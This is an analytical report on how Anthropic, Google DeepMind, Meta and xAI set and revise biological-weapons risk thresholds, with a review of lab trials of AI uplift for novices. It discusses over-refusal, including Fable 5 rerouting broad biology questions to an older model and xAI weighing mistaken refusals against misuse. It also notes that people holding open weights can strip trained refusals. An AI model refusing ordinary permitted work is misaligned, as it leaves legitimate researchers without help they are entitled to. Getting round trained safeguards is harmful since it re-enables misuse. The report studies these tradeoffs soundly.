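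Critics were already watching for this sort of revision. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, came out in the same month as *Activating ASL3 Protections*. Two months earlier, Anthropic had dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. In its view, the commitment added complexity for little benefit. Dropping it meant that Anthropic could put a model under ASL-3 before deciding what would count as evidence for ASL-4.

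### Version 3.0 and the end of the pledge to pause

Anthropic described its first policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, explains that this meant Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, no longer includes that pledge.

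The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic recommends that every developer be able to make a strong argument that its models do not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely, and that an outside body ideally judge the argument. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

It made two new promises in place of the old one. The first is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of safety goals against which Anthropic will publicly grade itself, though it does not regard them as hard commitments. An early goal was to launch ambitious research projects on information security. On April 2, Anthropic reported in its running record of changes to the policy that it had done so and replaced the goal with more detailed ones (Anthropic, 2026). Outsiders can check whether a project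 has started, but starting one is much easier than achieving the security it is for.

The second is a Risk Report every three to six months, which covers what the models can do, who might misuse them, how well the safeguards work, and whether Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve each report and make the final decision about releasing models. If Anthropic's case relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from rival models, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must also approve. This is a stronger check than the one in OpenAI's similar clause about rivals, which leaves the initial decision to management.

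Anthropic would still delay a model in two situations, according to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8. The first is when Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors. The second is when all relevant competitors can show that they have strong safety measures, in which case Anthropic will match them. Both commitments apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by their ability to automate AI research, so a model could cross both biological thresholds without triggering either commitment. Anthropic does say that it remains free to pause in other circumstances and would strongly consider doing so.

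#### Anthropic's reasons

In the post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) said that the old policy had pushed the company to build better filters and encouraged other developers to adopt similar frameworks. Anthropic had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would be clear enough to persuade governments and other companies to act, but this mostly did not happen.

Biology was Anthropic's main example of what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly, so it can no longer make a strong argument that the risk is low. Passing those tests doesn't establish that the risk is high, either. Longer laboratory studies might settle the matter, but by the time one is finished, the company has a more powerful model. Anthropic can take precautions itself, but uncertainty is a weak argument for asking every other company to do the same.

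Anthropic also cited a turn in American politics toward competitiveness and away from safety rules. Its other reason was that the highest levels of the old policy might require protection that no company can achieve alone, such as security against the most capable state hackers, which the think tank RAND considers impossible at present. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels in a way that made them easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

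All of this rests on the claim that if a careful developer pauses and the others do not, the least careful ones will set the pace of development, and the careful one will lose its influence and its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen.

#### What critics say

The blogger Zvi, who also criticized OpenAI's revised framework, objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He describes flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle, so he pays less attention than usual to its exact wording.

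The objection about broken promises is hard to answer. A pledge to pause is useful only when a developer has strong reasons not to pause, and it was already clear in 2023 that competitors might not follow. Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, when no competitor is close behind and when competitors are also being careful, and these are the ones in which delay puts it at the least disadvantage. Anthropic can reply that it is better to withdraw a promise openly than to keep it on paper and break it under pressure, and it did publish its reasons before reaching the higher levels. This is a good defense of its honesty, but it does not help someone who took a job at Anthropic, or argued against regulation, because they believed the pledge would hold.

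The argument about competition is stronger, but it depends on whether the world would be less safe if Anthropic fell behind. Anthropic may be right that it would. But investors have valued the company at $965 billion, and that valuation depends on its staying near the front, so its own opinion should not count for much.

Outside reviewers could help here, and Anthropic's conditions for them are unusually specific about conflicts of interest. A reviewing organization may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The people who do the review, and their superiors, may not have a financial interest in the company or a family member, partner or housemate there. Reviewers also should not be teams whose success depends "entirely" on work for Anthropic and similar companies, though an evaluator that earns half its income from AI developers would meet this condition. The policy requires an outside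 review only when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out important information, so a biological finding alone would not trigger one. Since April 2026, however, the Trust has been able to request a review of any report, and it must approve the choice of reviewers.

### CB-1 and CB-2

The new policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic's system cards call CB-1 and CB-2. They no longer cover radiological or nuclear weapons. CB-1 covers known weapons and is nearly the same as the old CBRN-3. CB-2 covers novel weapons. Anthropic has changed the definition of CB-2 once, replacing the wording in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) with the current wording, which took effect on May 26, 2026.

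| | CB-1 | CB-2, February 2026 | CB-2, since May 26, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | People with a basic technical background | Threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs |
| How much help | Significant | Significant | Enough to replace a world-leading specialist whom the team would otherwise have to recruit |
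| Possible harm | Catastrophic | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

The revision made one part of the threshold harder to reach and another easier. A model now has to substitute for one of perhaps a few hundred top specialists, where before it only had to help significantly, but the weapon no longer has to be far worse than COVID-19. Anthropic says the new wording better matches the threat it is worried about. This is reasonable, since "significant help" is vague and the shortage of top specialists may well be what prevents such attacks.

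Two weeks later, however, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic offers its Fable models to the general public and restricts direct access to its Mythos models to vetted users. It treated the new model as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that it did not cross CB-2. It said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models, and that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

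These two findings are compatible under the May definition. For example, a well-funded group of recent biology graduates trying to develop a new weapon might use the model to read the literature faster, avoid some mistakes and save months of work, which would be significant uplift. If they still fail because the hardest step requires judgment that only a few hundred people have, the model has not crossed CB-2. Anthropic claims that Mythos 5 can make such a team considerably better but can't replace the missing specialist. The boundary is blurry, though, because a model that helps with nine-tenths of a specialist's work may let the team manage the rest by trial and error.

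The February definition would have made the finding harder to defend. The phrase "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" nearly repeats that definition's description of who gets help and how much. Anthropic could still have argued that the resulting weapons would not be far worse than COVID-19, so the old wording might not have changed the result. There is also no public evidence that Anthropic rewrote the threshold to keep Mythos 5 below it. But because Anthropic revised the threshold two weeks before announcing a close decision about it, outsiders can't tell whether the new definition is better or just more convenient.

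The change in the burden of proof may matter more than the change in wording. Version 2.2 had a higher threshold, CBRN-4, for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state program with its own experts. Anthropic expected this threshold to require ASL-4 safeguards, and before releasing a model under ASL-3, it had to confirm that those stricter safeguards were unnecessary. It could easily confirm this for Opus 4 in 2025, because it considered the model far from the threshold. It might well have been unable to do so for Mythos 5, given how unclear it found the decision. Under the current policy, Anthropic is expected to discuss in its Risk Reports whether it believes it has crossed a threshold, so it can now answer no even if it is unsure.

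#### Later findings and outside review

Anthropic's models seem to have been approaching CB-2 for some time. *CB Threat Models*, hugobowne's summary of Anthropic's assessments, records that Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, had probably crossed CB-1 and could save even experts substantial time. In July, Anthropic rated Claude Opus 5 the same as Mythos 5, at CB-1 but not CB-2. On September 1, it said it had reached the same conclusion for Claude Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". It released the public version, Fable 5.1, with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

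MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* recommends that Anthropic work with third parties on new CB-2 tests, run more tests with human participants, and commission independent risk assessments. As far as the reviewers know, Anthropic had last introduced a new automated test for CB-2 on May 28, three months before it released Mythos 5.1, which is a long time at the current pace of development. Tests with human participants would be more informative than automated ones, but they are slow.

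#### What would follow if a model crossed CB-2

Anthropic would have to do fairly little if one of its models crossed CB-2. It plans to apply safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon, and share policy recommendations with governments. It recommends a much stricter standard for the industry, under which a developer should be able to argue that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to get past the filters or steal the weights. Anthropic hopes to see this standard across the industry but has not committed to meeting it.

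An advantage of a modest consequence is that it gives Anthropic less reason to avoid finding that a model has crossed the threshold. A company that would have to withdraw its best product would have a very strong incentive to conclude that its model hadn't crossed the threshold. Anthropic still has some of this incentive, because announcing that a model can replace a leading weapons specialist would alarm customers and regulators whatever the policy required.

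In practice, Anthropic already goes somewhat beyond the CB-1 minimum. Zvi complains in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Fable 5 hands a "sometimes comically" broad range of biological questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic is therefore selling a product that is worse at biology than it could be, which is the best evidence that the company takes the risk seriously. But it could considerably narrow the filters that redirect these questions and still comply with its policy, as long as they remained as robust as the original ASL-3 filters.

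### Spending on health and biology

Anthropic's largest announced commitment to outside work in this area is a four-year, $200 million partnership with the Gates Foundation. Only part of it concerns disease, so counting the whole sum would overstate Anthropic's biodefense spending. Work against natural disease can have the side benefit of helping in a deliberate attack, for instance by leading to better vaccines.

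Anthropic does not appear to have bought shares in or acquired a biodefense company, or given a grant to an organization that works mainly on biodefense. Coefficient Bio, which it reportedly bought, is a general biotech start-up. Anthropic has promised model credits to Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab and helped pay for research into whether AI helps novices in the laboratory. Some of its employees have donated their own money to SecureBio, one of the organizations behind Anthropic's tests.

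None of this gives Anthropic an obvious financial reason to exaggerate the biological threat. Its main conflict of interest gives it a reason to understate the threat, because it sells the models it rates. It also now does its own biological research, so it has a growing interest in models that answer biologists' questions freely. The same executives who are responsible for that business decide whether a model has crossed CB-2.

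## The frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and Google's own biodefense work

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also publish frameworks that cover biological weapons. Google bases its framework on a capability threshold, much as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Meta starts from the catastrophes it wants to prevent, and since June 2026 xAI has relied on a general judgment that the risk is acceptable. Meta lets anyone download some of its models, which makes most of the usual safeguards useless for those models. Google's sister company Isomorphic Labs designs drugs commercially, and in July 2026 the two announced a joint program against outbreaks and biological attacks.

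### Google's critical level and the margin below it

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1 of April 17, sets "critical capability levels" at which a model without safeguards could pose a severe risk. Google calls the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons CBRN uplift level 1. A model reaches it by giving "low to medium resourced actors" enough help in certain reference scenarios to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Google measures that additional harm against a fixed baseline, a world without generative AI.

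Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. If a model raised the yearly chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, expected deaths would rise by 100 a year, although an attack would still be very unlikely. Google can test what a model knows, but it has to estimate those probabilities.

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a further threshold for models that could help experts make new weapons. Google doesn't, so a model that helped only a well-funded team of experts could stay below its critical level. Version 3.1 of Google's framework added a lower "tracked capability level" for help that creates a material risk of attacks with significant but not severe harm. Google requires safeguards and an internal review for models at this level, but not a safety case, which is a structured argument that a model is safe enough to release.

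Google also sets an "alert threshold" below the critical level. It tests its models at intervals, and a model could improve a lot between two rounds of tests, so the threshold is low enough that a model should set off the alert before it can reach the critical level unnoticed. Google then examines how close the model is, with outside experts if needed, and draws up a response. This usually means more safeguards, but if Google finds that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, it may move the alert threshold instead. That is reasonable when a test turns out to be too easy, but it makes the early warning depend on Google's judgment at the time.

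Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, had reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an outside summary of Google's disclosure, and Google kept its mitigations in place. Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* reported that Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, said in July that the company's evaluations had not shown a model at the critical level for biology. Her statement leaves open whether any Gemini model has passed the lower alert threshold for biology, and it can't cover models released since.

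King also said that Google would not launch a model that had reached a critical level without appropriate mitigations. The framework is consistent with this, but when Google judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may take into account that a rival's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards. OpenAI has a similar clause but must announce when it uses it, which Google does not promise to do. So although the baseline for reaching the critical level is fixed, Google's standard for releasing a model that has reached it can fall if the rest of the industry's does.

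### Meta's three outcomes

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, now in its second version, names three chemical and biological outcomes that the company wants to prevent:

- CB 1: people with low or moderate skill obtain known weapons of medium impact.
- CB 2: a skilled and well-resourced group produces a high-impact weapon equivalent to a known one.
- CB 3: a skilled group with extensive resources develops a biological weapon with new capabilities.

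CB 2 covers an expert who uses a model to reproduce a known threat, a case that neither of OpenAI's two thresholds covers. For each outcome, Meta describes one or more scenarios and tests how much a model without safeguards would contribute to them.

A model is High if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to any scenario. It is Critical if continuing to develop it could do so, or if releasing it could "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta can't reduce the risk. These ratings measure how much the model contributes, not how bad the result would be, so a model that helps beginners toward CB 1 and one that helps experts toward CB 3 can both be High.

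Meta promises to release a High model only with tested safeguards that reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". For a Critical model, it also promises to stop development unless the risk is within acceptable levels. But its promise to protect model weights is oddly weaker for Critical models, where it applies only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Meta doesn't attach that qualification to High models.

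In practice, Meta uses much the same safeguards as its competitors. Meta says its main model, Muse Spark, strongly resists requests about biological and chemical weapons, and credits the filtering of training data, safety training and guardrails around the finished system. The company has also promised to publish a report with each frontier release, including comparisons with human experts where available and relevant.

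### The number xAI removed

xAI, which makes the Grok models and also trades as SpaceXAI, used to have a numerical limit. In its framework of December 30, 2025, xAI (2025) said that it would accept a model for release if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on a biology and chemistry test built with SecureBio. The limit measured refusals and not knowledge, so a very capable model could pass as long as it kept quiet. But it was a clear promise, and anyone with access to the test could have checked it.

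The version in force since June 30, 2026 contains no such number. xAI (2026) now promises to develop, release or use a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable, with a safety margin. xAI refers to thresholds and risk tiers without specifying where they lie for biology. The new version describes a fuller process, largely in the vocabulary of the European Union's code of practice for AI models. xAI will assess each kind of risk at least once a year, estimate its probability and severity, and watch for problems after release.

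xAI promises refusal training, standing instructions to the model, and filters for questions about weapons. It describes its most basic safeguard as training models to decline requests that show clear intent to engage in "criminal or dual-use activity". Much vaccine research is dual-use, so taken literally, this means Grok would refuse to help many of the scientists xAI wants as customers. The wording is probably careless, but little else in the document shows which requests the models should refuse.

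The best public evidence of how the safeguards perform comes from LatchBio, which tests AI models on biological work. xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026), published on September 1, summarizes the results for Grok 4.6. LatchBio gave the model routine biological tasks and 46 that looked like ordinary research but concealed a hazard, for example in a mislabeled file. Grok refused 59.2% of the hazardous tasks, more than any other frontier system tested, and completed 64.8% of the routine ones. It was the only model to score above 50% on both.

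Under xAI's old limit of 1 in 20, Grok would have had to refuse at least 44 of the 46 hazardous tasks, and it refused about 27 on average. The comparison is a little unfair, because LatchBio designed its tasks to deceive and the old limit applied to a different test. Even if Grok's result was the best in the industry, it left about 19 disguised requests unrefused, though it may have failed at some of those tasks. xAI calls LatchBio's analysis independent but doesn't say in its post who paid for it.

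xAI considers the danger of refusing legitimate biologists "as equally serious as the risk of aiding malicious use". There is something to this. Mistaken refusals can happen every day and can hold up people who monitor outbreaks, while would-be attackers are rare. But a biologist who gets a refusal can usually find another way to do the work, and nobody can reverse a successful attack. xAI's framework also allows for trusted access, which would reduce the cost to biologists. Anthropic makes the opposite choice when it passes many biological questions from Fable 5 to an older model. In xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), the company promises never to "fall back to other models".

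The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave xAI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral failing grades for their overall safety work. The index covers much more than biology and appeared before LatchBio's results.

### Who could stop a release

| | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers action | An alert threshold, then a critical level for help to people with low or medium resources | A model that could substantially contribute to any of Meta's scenarios | A judgment that a risk is unacceptable, with no published biological limit |
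| What must follow | Safeguards, a safety case and internal approval before public release | Tested safeguards that bring the risk down to moderate or lower | Measures that make the risk acceptable |
| Who decides | An internal "governance function" | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk | xAI names nobody |
| Is stopping an option? | Yes for public release; development can continue if security is adequate | Yes for release at High, and for development too at Critical | Yes for development, release and use |

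xAI's promise to stop is the broadest of the three on paper and probably the weakest in practice, because nobody outside the company could tell when it applied. Google promises less, but its critical level says enough for an outsider to argue that a particular model has reached it. Meta is the only one of the three to name the positions of the people who decide, which at least makes clear whom to blame.

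Google's decision to let development continue makes some sense for biology, because a novice can't get help from an unreleased model unless someone steals it. Google therefore recommends that models at the critical level have security strong enough to resist insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. It may accept weaker security if that matches what other companies give similar models, so here too industry practice can lower the standard.

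None of the three frameworks gives an outside body a vote. A review of *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* described the new version as better than the old one, but its governance section as thin and its external accountability as limited. The governance section is one short paragraph. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, seems to think something stronger is needed. In July he proposed a standards body for frontier AI, with technical experts on its staff, that would answer to the US government. The industry would fund it, Axios reported, so the body would need protection from its funders' influence.

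### When anyone can download the model

Most of these safeguards work only while people use a model through its developer's servers. If the developer publishes the weights, people can run the model on their own computers without the developer's filters or monitoring. The developer can't fix those copies or take them back.

Refusals trained into a model remain when its weights are released, but Google DeepMind acknowledges in its framework that people who have the weights may be able to remove those refusals. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data should last longer, because restoring missing knowledge is harder than removing refusals, although users can supply some of the missing material themselves. Before an open release, the developer therefore has to correctly assess what the model could do with no safeguards at all.

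Outsiders can inspect an openly released model, and hospitals or laboratories can use it without sending private data to a company. But *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a study of open-weight policy, found no commonly adopted standard for when or how developers should release advanced models openly. It proposes tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety.

A recent example is Muse Glimmer, which Meta released on August 10, 2026, under a license that permits nearly any use, as Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reported. It is a smaller model derived from Muse Spark, and it runs on a good home computer without an internet connection. Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, a copy of Meta's model card, includes a biological assessment that compares Muse Glimmer with two open models of similar size and a larger one, Kimi K3.

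| Test | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 (31B) | Qwen3.6 (27B) | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical virology questions | 37.0% | 43.5% | 33.7% | 48.0% |
| Multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology | 86.5% | 85.9% | 84.8% | 89.1% |
| Questions about laboratory protocols | 80.2% | 75.8% | 69.1% | 81.9% |

Meta concluded that Muse Glimmer is unlikely to make new threats possible because it is about as capable as other models of its size and less capable than larger open models. Meta also ran its own tests of the obstacles that would stop a real attacker. It rated the model "moderate or lower" based on the comparison and the tests. Its framework allows models with that rating to be released without special safeguards against biological misuse.

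This is an argument from marginal risk, and it is stronger here than in OpenAI's and Google's clauses about rivals. A competitor can later add filters to a model on its own servers, but Kimi K3 is already on other people's computers and will remain available to attackers. The argument doesn't establish that Muse Glimmer is safe, because Kimi K3 may also be dangerous, and the published table has no human scores for comparison. Convenience also matters, because a model that runs on one home computer is easier to use in secret than a larger one that may need rented servers, and the smaller model scored only 1.7 points lower on laboratory protocols.

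Meta's framework didn't require this assessment. Muse Glimmer is less capable than Muse Spark, so it doesn't count as "Frontier AI" under the framework, and Meta says it assessed the model "as a matter of prudence". That was the right decision, but the framework still exempts weaker models, even though a weaker model with open weights may give an attacker more usable help than a stronger one behind filters.

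Meta faces a harder decision with Muse Spark 1.2. In August it said it would release an open-weight version of this model, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*. Meta attributes Muse Spark's refusals partly to guardrails around the system, which would not be included in the download. If the model would be High without safeguards, it is hard to see how Meta could reduce the risk of an open release to moderate, as its framework requires.

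### Google's bioresilience program

On July 16, 2026, Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs announced a program to prevent, detect and respond to biological threats. Google DeepMind's *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) reports more than 15 partnerships over the previous 12 months with government bodies, biosecurity organizations and research groups. The announcement names none of the partners, so the number gives little idea of the scale, since a partnership could be anything from a large joint project to a single research group with access to a tool. Google DeepMind also takes part in Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab.

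Some of the work has started. Google already assesses and monitors Gemini for biological misuse, as its framework requires, and counts this as the preventive part of the program. It is also giving trusted researchers access to its latest AI systems to speed up the design of vaccines and other medical countermeasures. Isomorphic has set up a unit that would use its drug design software during an outbreak.

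Google also says it is helping to make new outbreaks cheaper to detect. Laboratories can use metagenomic sequencing to read all the genetic material in a sample, such as wastewater, which can reveal a pathogen nobody was looking for. This produces an enormous number of short fragments that a computer has to sort and identify. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that writes and improves algorithms, can make this processing faster and more accurate. Lower costs would let health agencies test more places more often. The announcement gives no figure for the savings and doesn't identify the surveillance programs that use the improved algorithms, so it is stronger evidence of what AlphaEvolve can do than of its having helped to find outbreaks.

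Google is also developing a biological version of SynthID, its method for putting a hidden mark in AI-generated material. Companies that make DNA to order could then check whether an AI model had designed a requested sequence, and look more closely at risky ones. The mark would show where a sequence came from, but not whether it is dangerous. An unmarked sequence could be natural or come from a model whose developer doesn't use the method. The method could therefore supplement the screening of orders and customers but not replace it, and it would work much better if many developers adopted it.

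Google is also exploring, at an earlier stage, whether AlphaGenome, a model of how genomes function, and its software for predicting what proteins do could help identify pathogens from their sequences. This could be especially useful for threats that don't match anything in a database, but so far Google presents it only as a possibility.

#### Isomorphic's role and the question of payment

Isomorphic Labs is a commercial company that builds on DeepMind's work on protein structures to design drugs. The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats* calls it DeepMind's "sister company", and both belong to Alphabet, Google's parent. The AI developer and the biodefense company therefore share an owner, whereas OpenAI bought shares in separate start-ups.

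Isomorphic's unit would work with governments and global health authorities to design countermeasures against natural pandemics and threats that people create by misusing AI. Faster design would save time in an emergency, although the drug would still need testing, manufacturing and approval. The announcement doesn't mention any countermeasure that the unit has already designed.

Alphabet could therefore profit from selling both Gemini and protection against the misuse of AI, though its interest in selling Gemini is almost certainly much stronger. Isomorphic's main business is ordinary drug discovery, which doesn't depend on public fear of an attack, so it gives Google little reason to exaggerate the danger.

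It is unclear how much Isomorphic could earn from this work. The announcement says the unit will support government bodies and non-profit organizations, but not whether either side would pay the other or who would own the rights to a drug. Governments might pay for the designs, Isomorphic might donate them, or it might charge little at first and earn money from the drug later. Google discloses that it is giving researchers access to its models, but not whether they pay for it or whether any partner also receives money.

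Giving partners access to models creates a less obvious conflict of interest. Google treats the release of models to trusted partners as "low-risk", according to Axios, and its framework lets it skip the full capability assessment for such releases if its internal governance function accepts the risk. Google therefore chooses both the partners and how much scrutiny their access needs. It counts organizations that help prevent misuse of its models in the same total as those that use the models against outbreaks. If one organization does both, it may hesitate to publish a harsh finding about Gemini while its research depends on Google's goodwill.

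## The laboratory trial of AI help for novices, and who paid for it

Developers estimate uplift mostly from written tests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public attempt to measure it in a physical laboratory. Four of the 77 novices who could use AI models completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the companies that make the models the novices used, partly funded the trial.

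### Earlier studies

Researchers had previously found little uplift. In January 2024, OpenAI gave 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students written questions about creating a biological threat, and let some of them use GPT-4 as well as the internet. GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, too little to rule out chance. Also in 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND had people plan a hypothetical attack with or without an AI model, and the plans were about equally viable. The RAND participants used public models that refused some requests, so their result partly reflects the safeguards.

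Nobody in either study did laboratory work. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) had Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience attempt a routine experiment with bacteria. Only ten people took part, about as many as in Anthropic's 2024 pilot, so the study could detect only a very large effect.

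### Eight weeks in the laboratory

Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the larger trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. It recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from a biological field, so they were novices in the sense OpenAI and Anthropic use in their thresholds. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions.

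Everyone took a short course in using AI models before a statistician randomly assigned them to the two groups. The AI group could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, with the safety filters switched off. The other group could search the web and watch videos, but the researchers blocked AI tools. Nobody in either group could ask another person for help. The laboratory was fully equipped, but participants received little more than a list of goals and had to work out the methods and choose the materials themselves.

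The trial had five tasks, all using low-risk materials. Three of them, the core tasks, together served as a proxy for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The head counts below for single tasks are calculated from the percentages in Active Site's plain-language summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | AI and internet (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
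|---|---|---|
| Handling small amounts of liquid (warm-up) | 63 (82%) | 59 (78%) |
| Growing human cells (core) | 53 (69%) | 42 (55%) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 12 (16%) | 14 (18%) |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 14 (18%) | 9 (12%) |
| Measuring genetic material | 8 (10%) | 5 (7%) |
| All three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |

The clearest sign of AI help was in growing cells, where the AI group had 11 more successes and reached them about six days sooner. The difference in successes narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.059). It was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, where 51 of 64 succeeded with AI and 40 of 64 without it. This second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because excluding dropouts can unbalance randomly assigned groups and the researchers did not adjust for testing several tasks.

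The AI group also got further within the tasks. Hong and colleagues broke four of them into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on every step except the last step of assembling DNA.

### What nine completions can show

Based on pilot work, the researchers had expected far more people to finish the core tasks, about 14 in the internet group and 31 in the AI group. A gap that wide would have been easy to detect. Only five people in the internet group finished, so the AI group would have needed 13 completions to pass the trial's significance test. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial with so few completions would have had about a 36% chance of detecting it, and a 73% chance if AI had tripled them.

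The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the internet group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. If two more participants in the AI group had succeeded, its success rate would have been higher than the internet group's.

The team also fitted a statistical model that pooled results from all five tasks and allowed for differences in difficulty and personal skill. Using this model, they estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 out of 100 novices could do such a task using the internet, the estimate implies that about 28 could do it with AI, though any number from 15 to 52 would be plausible. For the whole core sequence, they estimated a multiple of 1.32, with a 95% interval from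 0.69 to 2.35. In a group of 77, that interval corresponds to anywhere from three or four completions to 12.

The model's estimated probability of some benefit on a typical task was about 85%. But the researchers added this analysis post hoc, because low completion rates had weakened the planned one, and post-hoc analyses leave more room for choices that happen to favor one answer. Mid-2025 AI models therefore probably helped a little, and an enormous effect is unlikely.

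This does not establish that the models were safe. An attacker might have more time than eight weeks of half-days, and more determination than a paid volunteer. Success was also spread unevenly, which the average doesn't show. In the internet group, nine people produced the virus and 14 assembled the DNA. If success at the two tasks were independent, one or two people would have managed both, but five did. A few people were evidently much better at this than the rest, and an attacker would want to recruit them. The trial was too small to measure how much AI helps such people.

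The trial also doesn't establish that the models were dangerous. Participants didn't have to find equipment or buy materials, as an attacker would. They did the tasks separately, some in simplified form, and the harmless virus they made is generally easier to produce than influenza. Even the people who completed all three core tasks were far from being able to make a weapon. Five of them had no AI help, which is a reason to worry about what novices can already do, regardless of what AI adds.

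The result surprised experts. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict it: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The median forecasts amount to about nine completions with the internet and 21 with AI. Virologists' forecasts were furthest off, at about 23 and 31.

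Of the 65 survey respondents who answered again after learning the trial's result, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak caused by people in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, which seems about the right change for one trial with nine completions.

### Why AI looks more helpful on a computer

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, on which o3 beat 94% of experts, has 322 questions about problems that come up in virus research, many of them with photographs. The novices in Active Site's trial could use o3 and other leading models, so a weak choice of models does not explain their results.

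AI models also helped novices with biology tasks done entirely at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They outscored experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets with expert scores. That comparison may favor the novices, because they had ample time and the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question. The study came from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers.

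A common explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, argues that biologists learn by repeated failure under a mentor, and that even moving liquid with a pipette can take a student more than 50 attempts. This must be part of the answer, but it only partly fits the trial's results. More than half of the internet group learned to grow human cells without a mentor, and AI seemed to help most with that hands-on task. AI gave no visible advantage in completing the DNA assembly, which begins with a lot of planning on a computer.

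Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks for SecureBio and RAND in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*. They found that the models often gave bad advice about which pieces of DNA to use, a likely reason for the lack of uplift. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, but many had ordered several pieces and then used the wrong ones. On the new count, only 29 people went into their last attempt with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded, compared with 21% of the original 56.

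The 41% probably overestimates what everyone could have done with good advice. People who noticed a model's mistakes may also have been more careful at the bench, and Rodriguez and colleagues partly acknowledge this by calling the figure an upper limit. Still, the reanalysis undermines the comforting view that hands-on skill is a fixed barrier no chatbot can lower. Developers can correct bad advice much faster than people can acquire years of practice.

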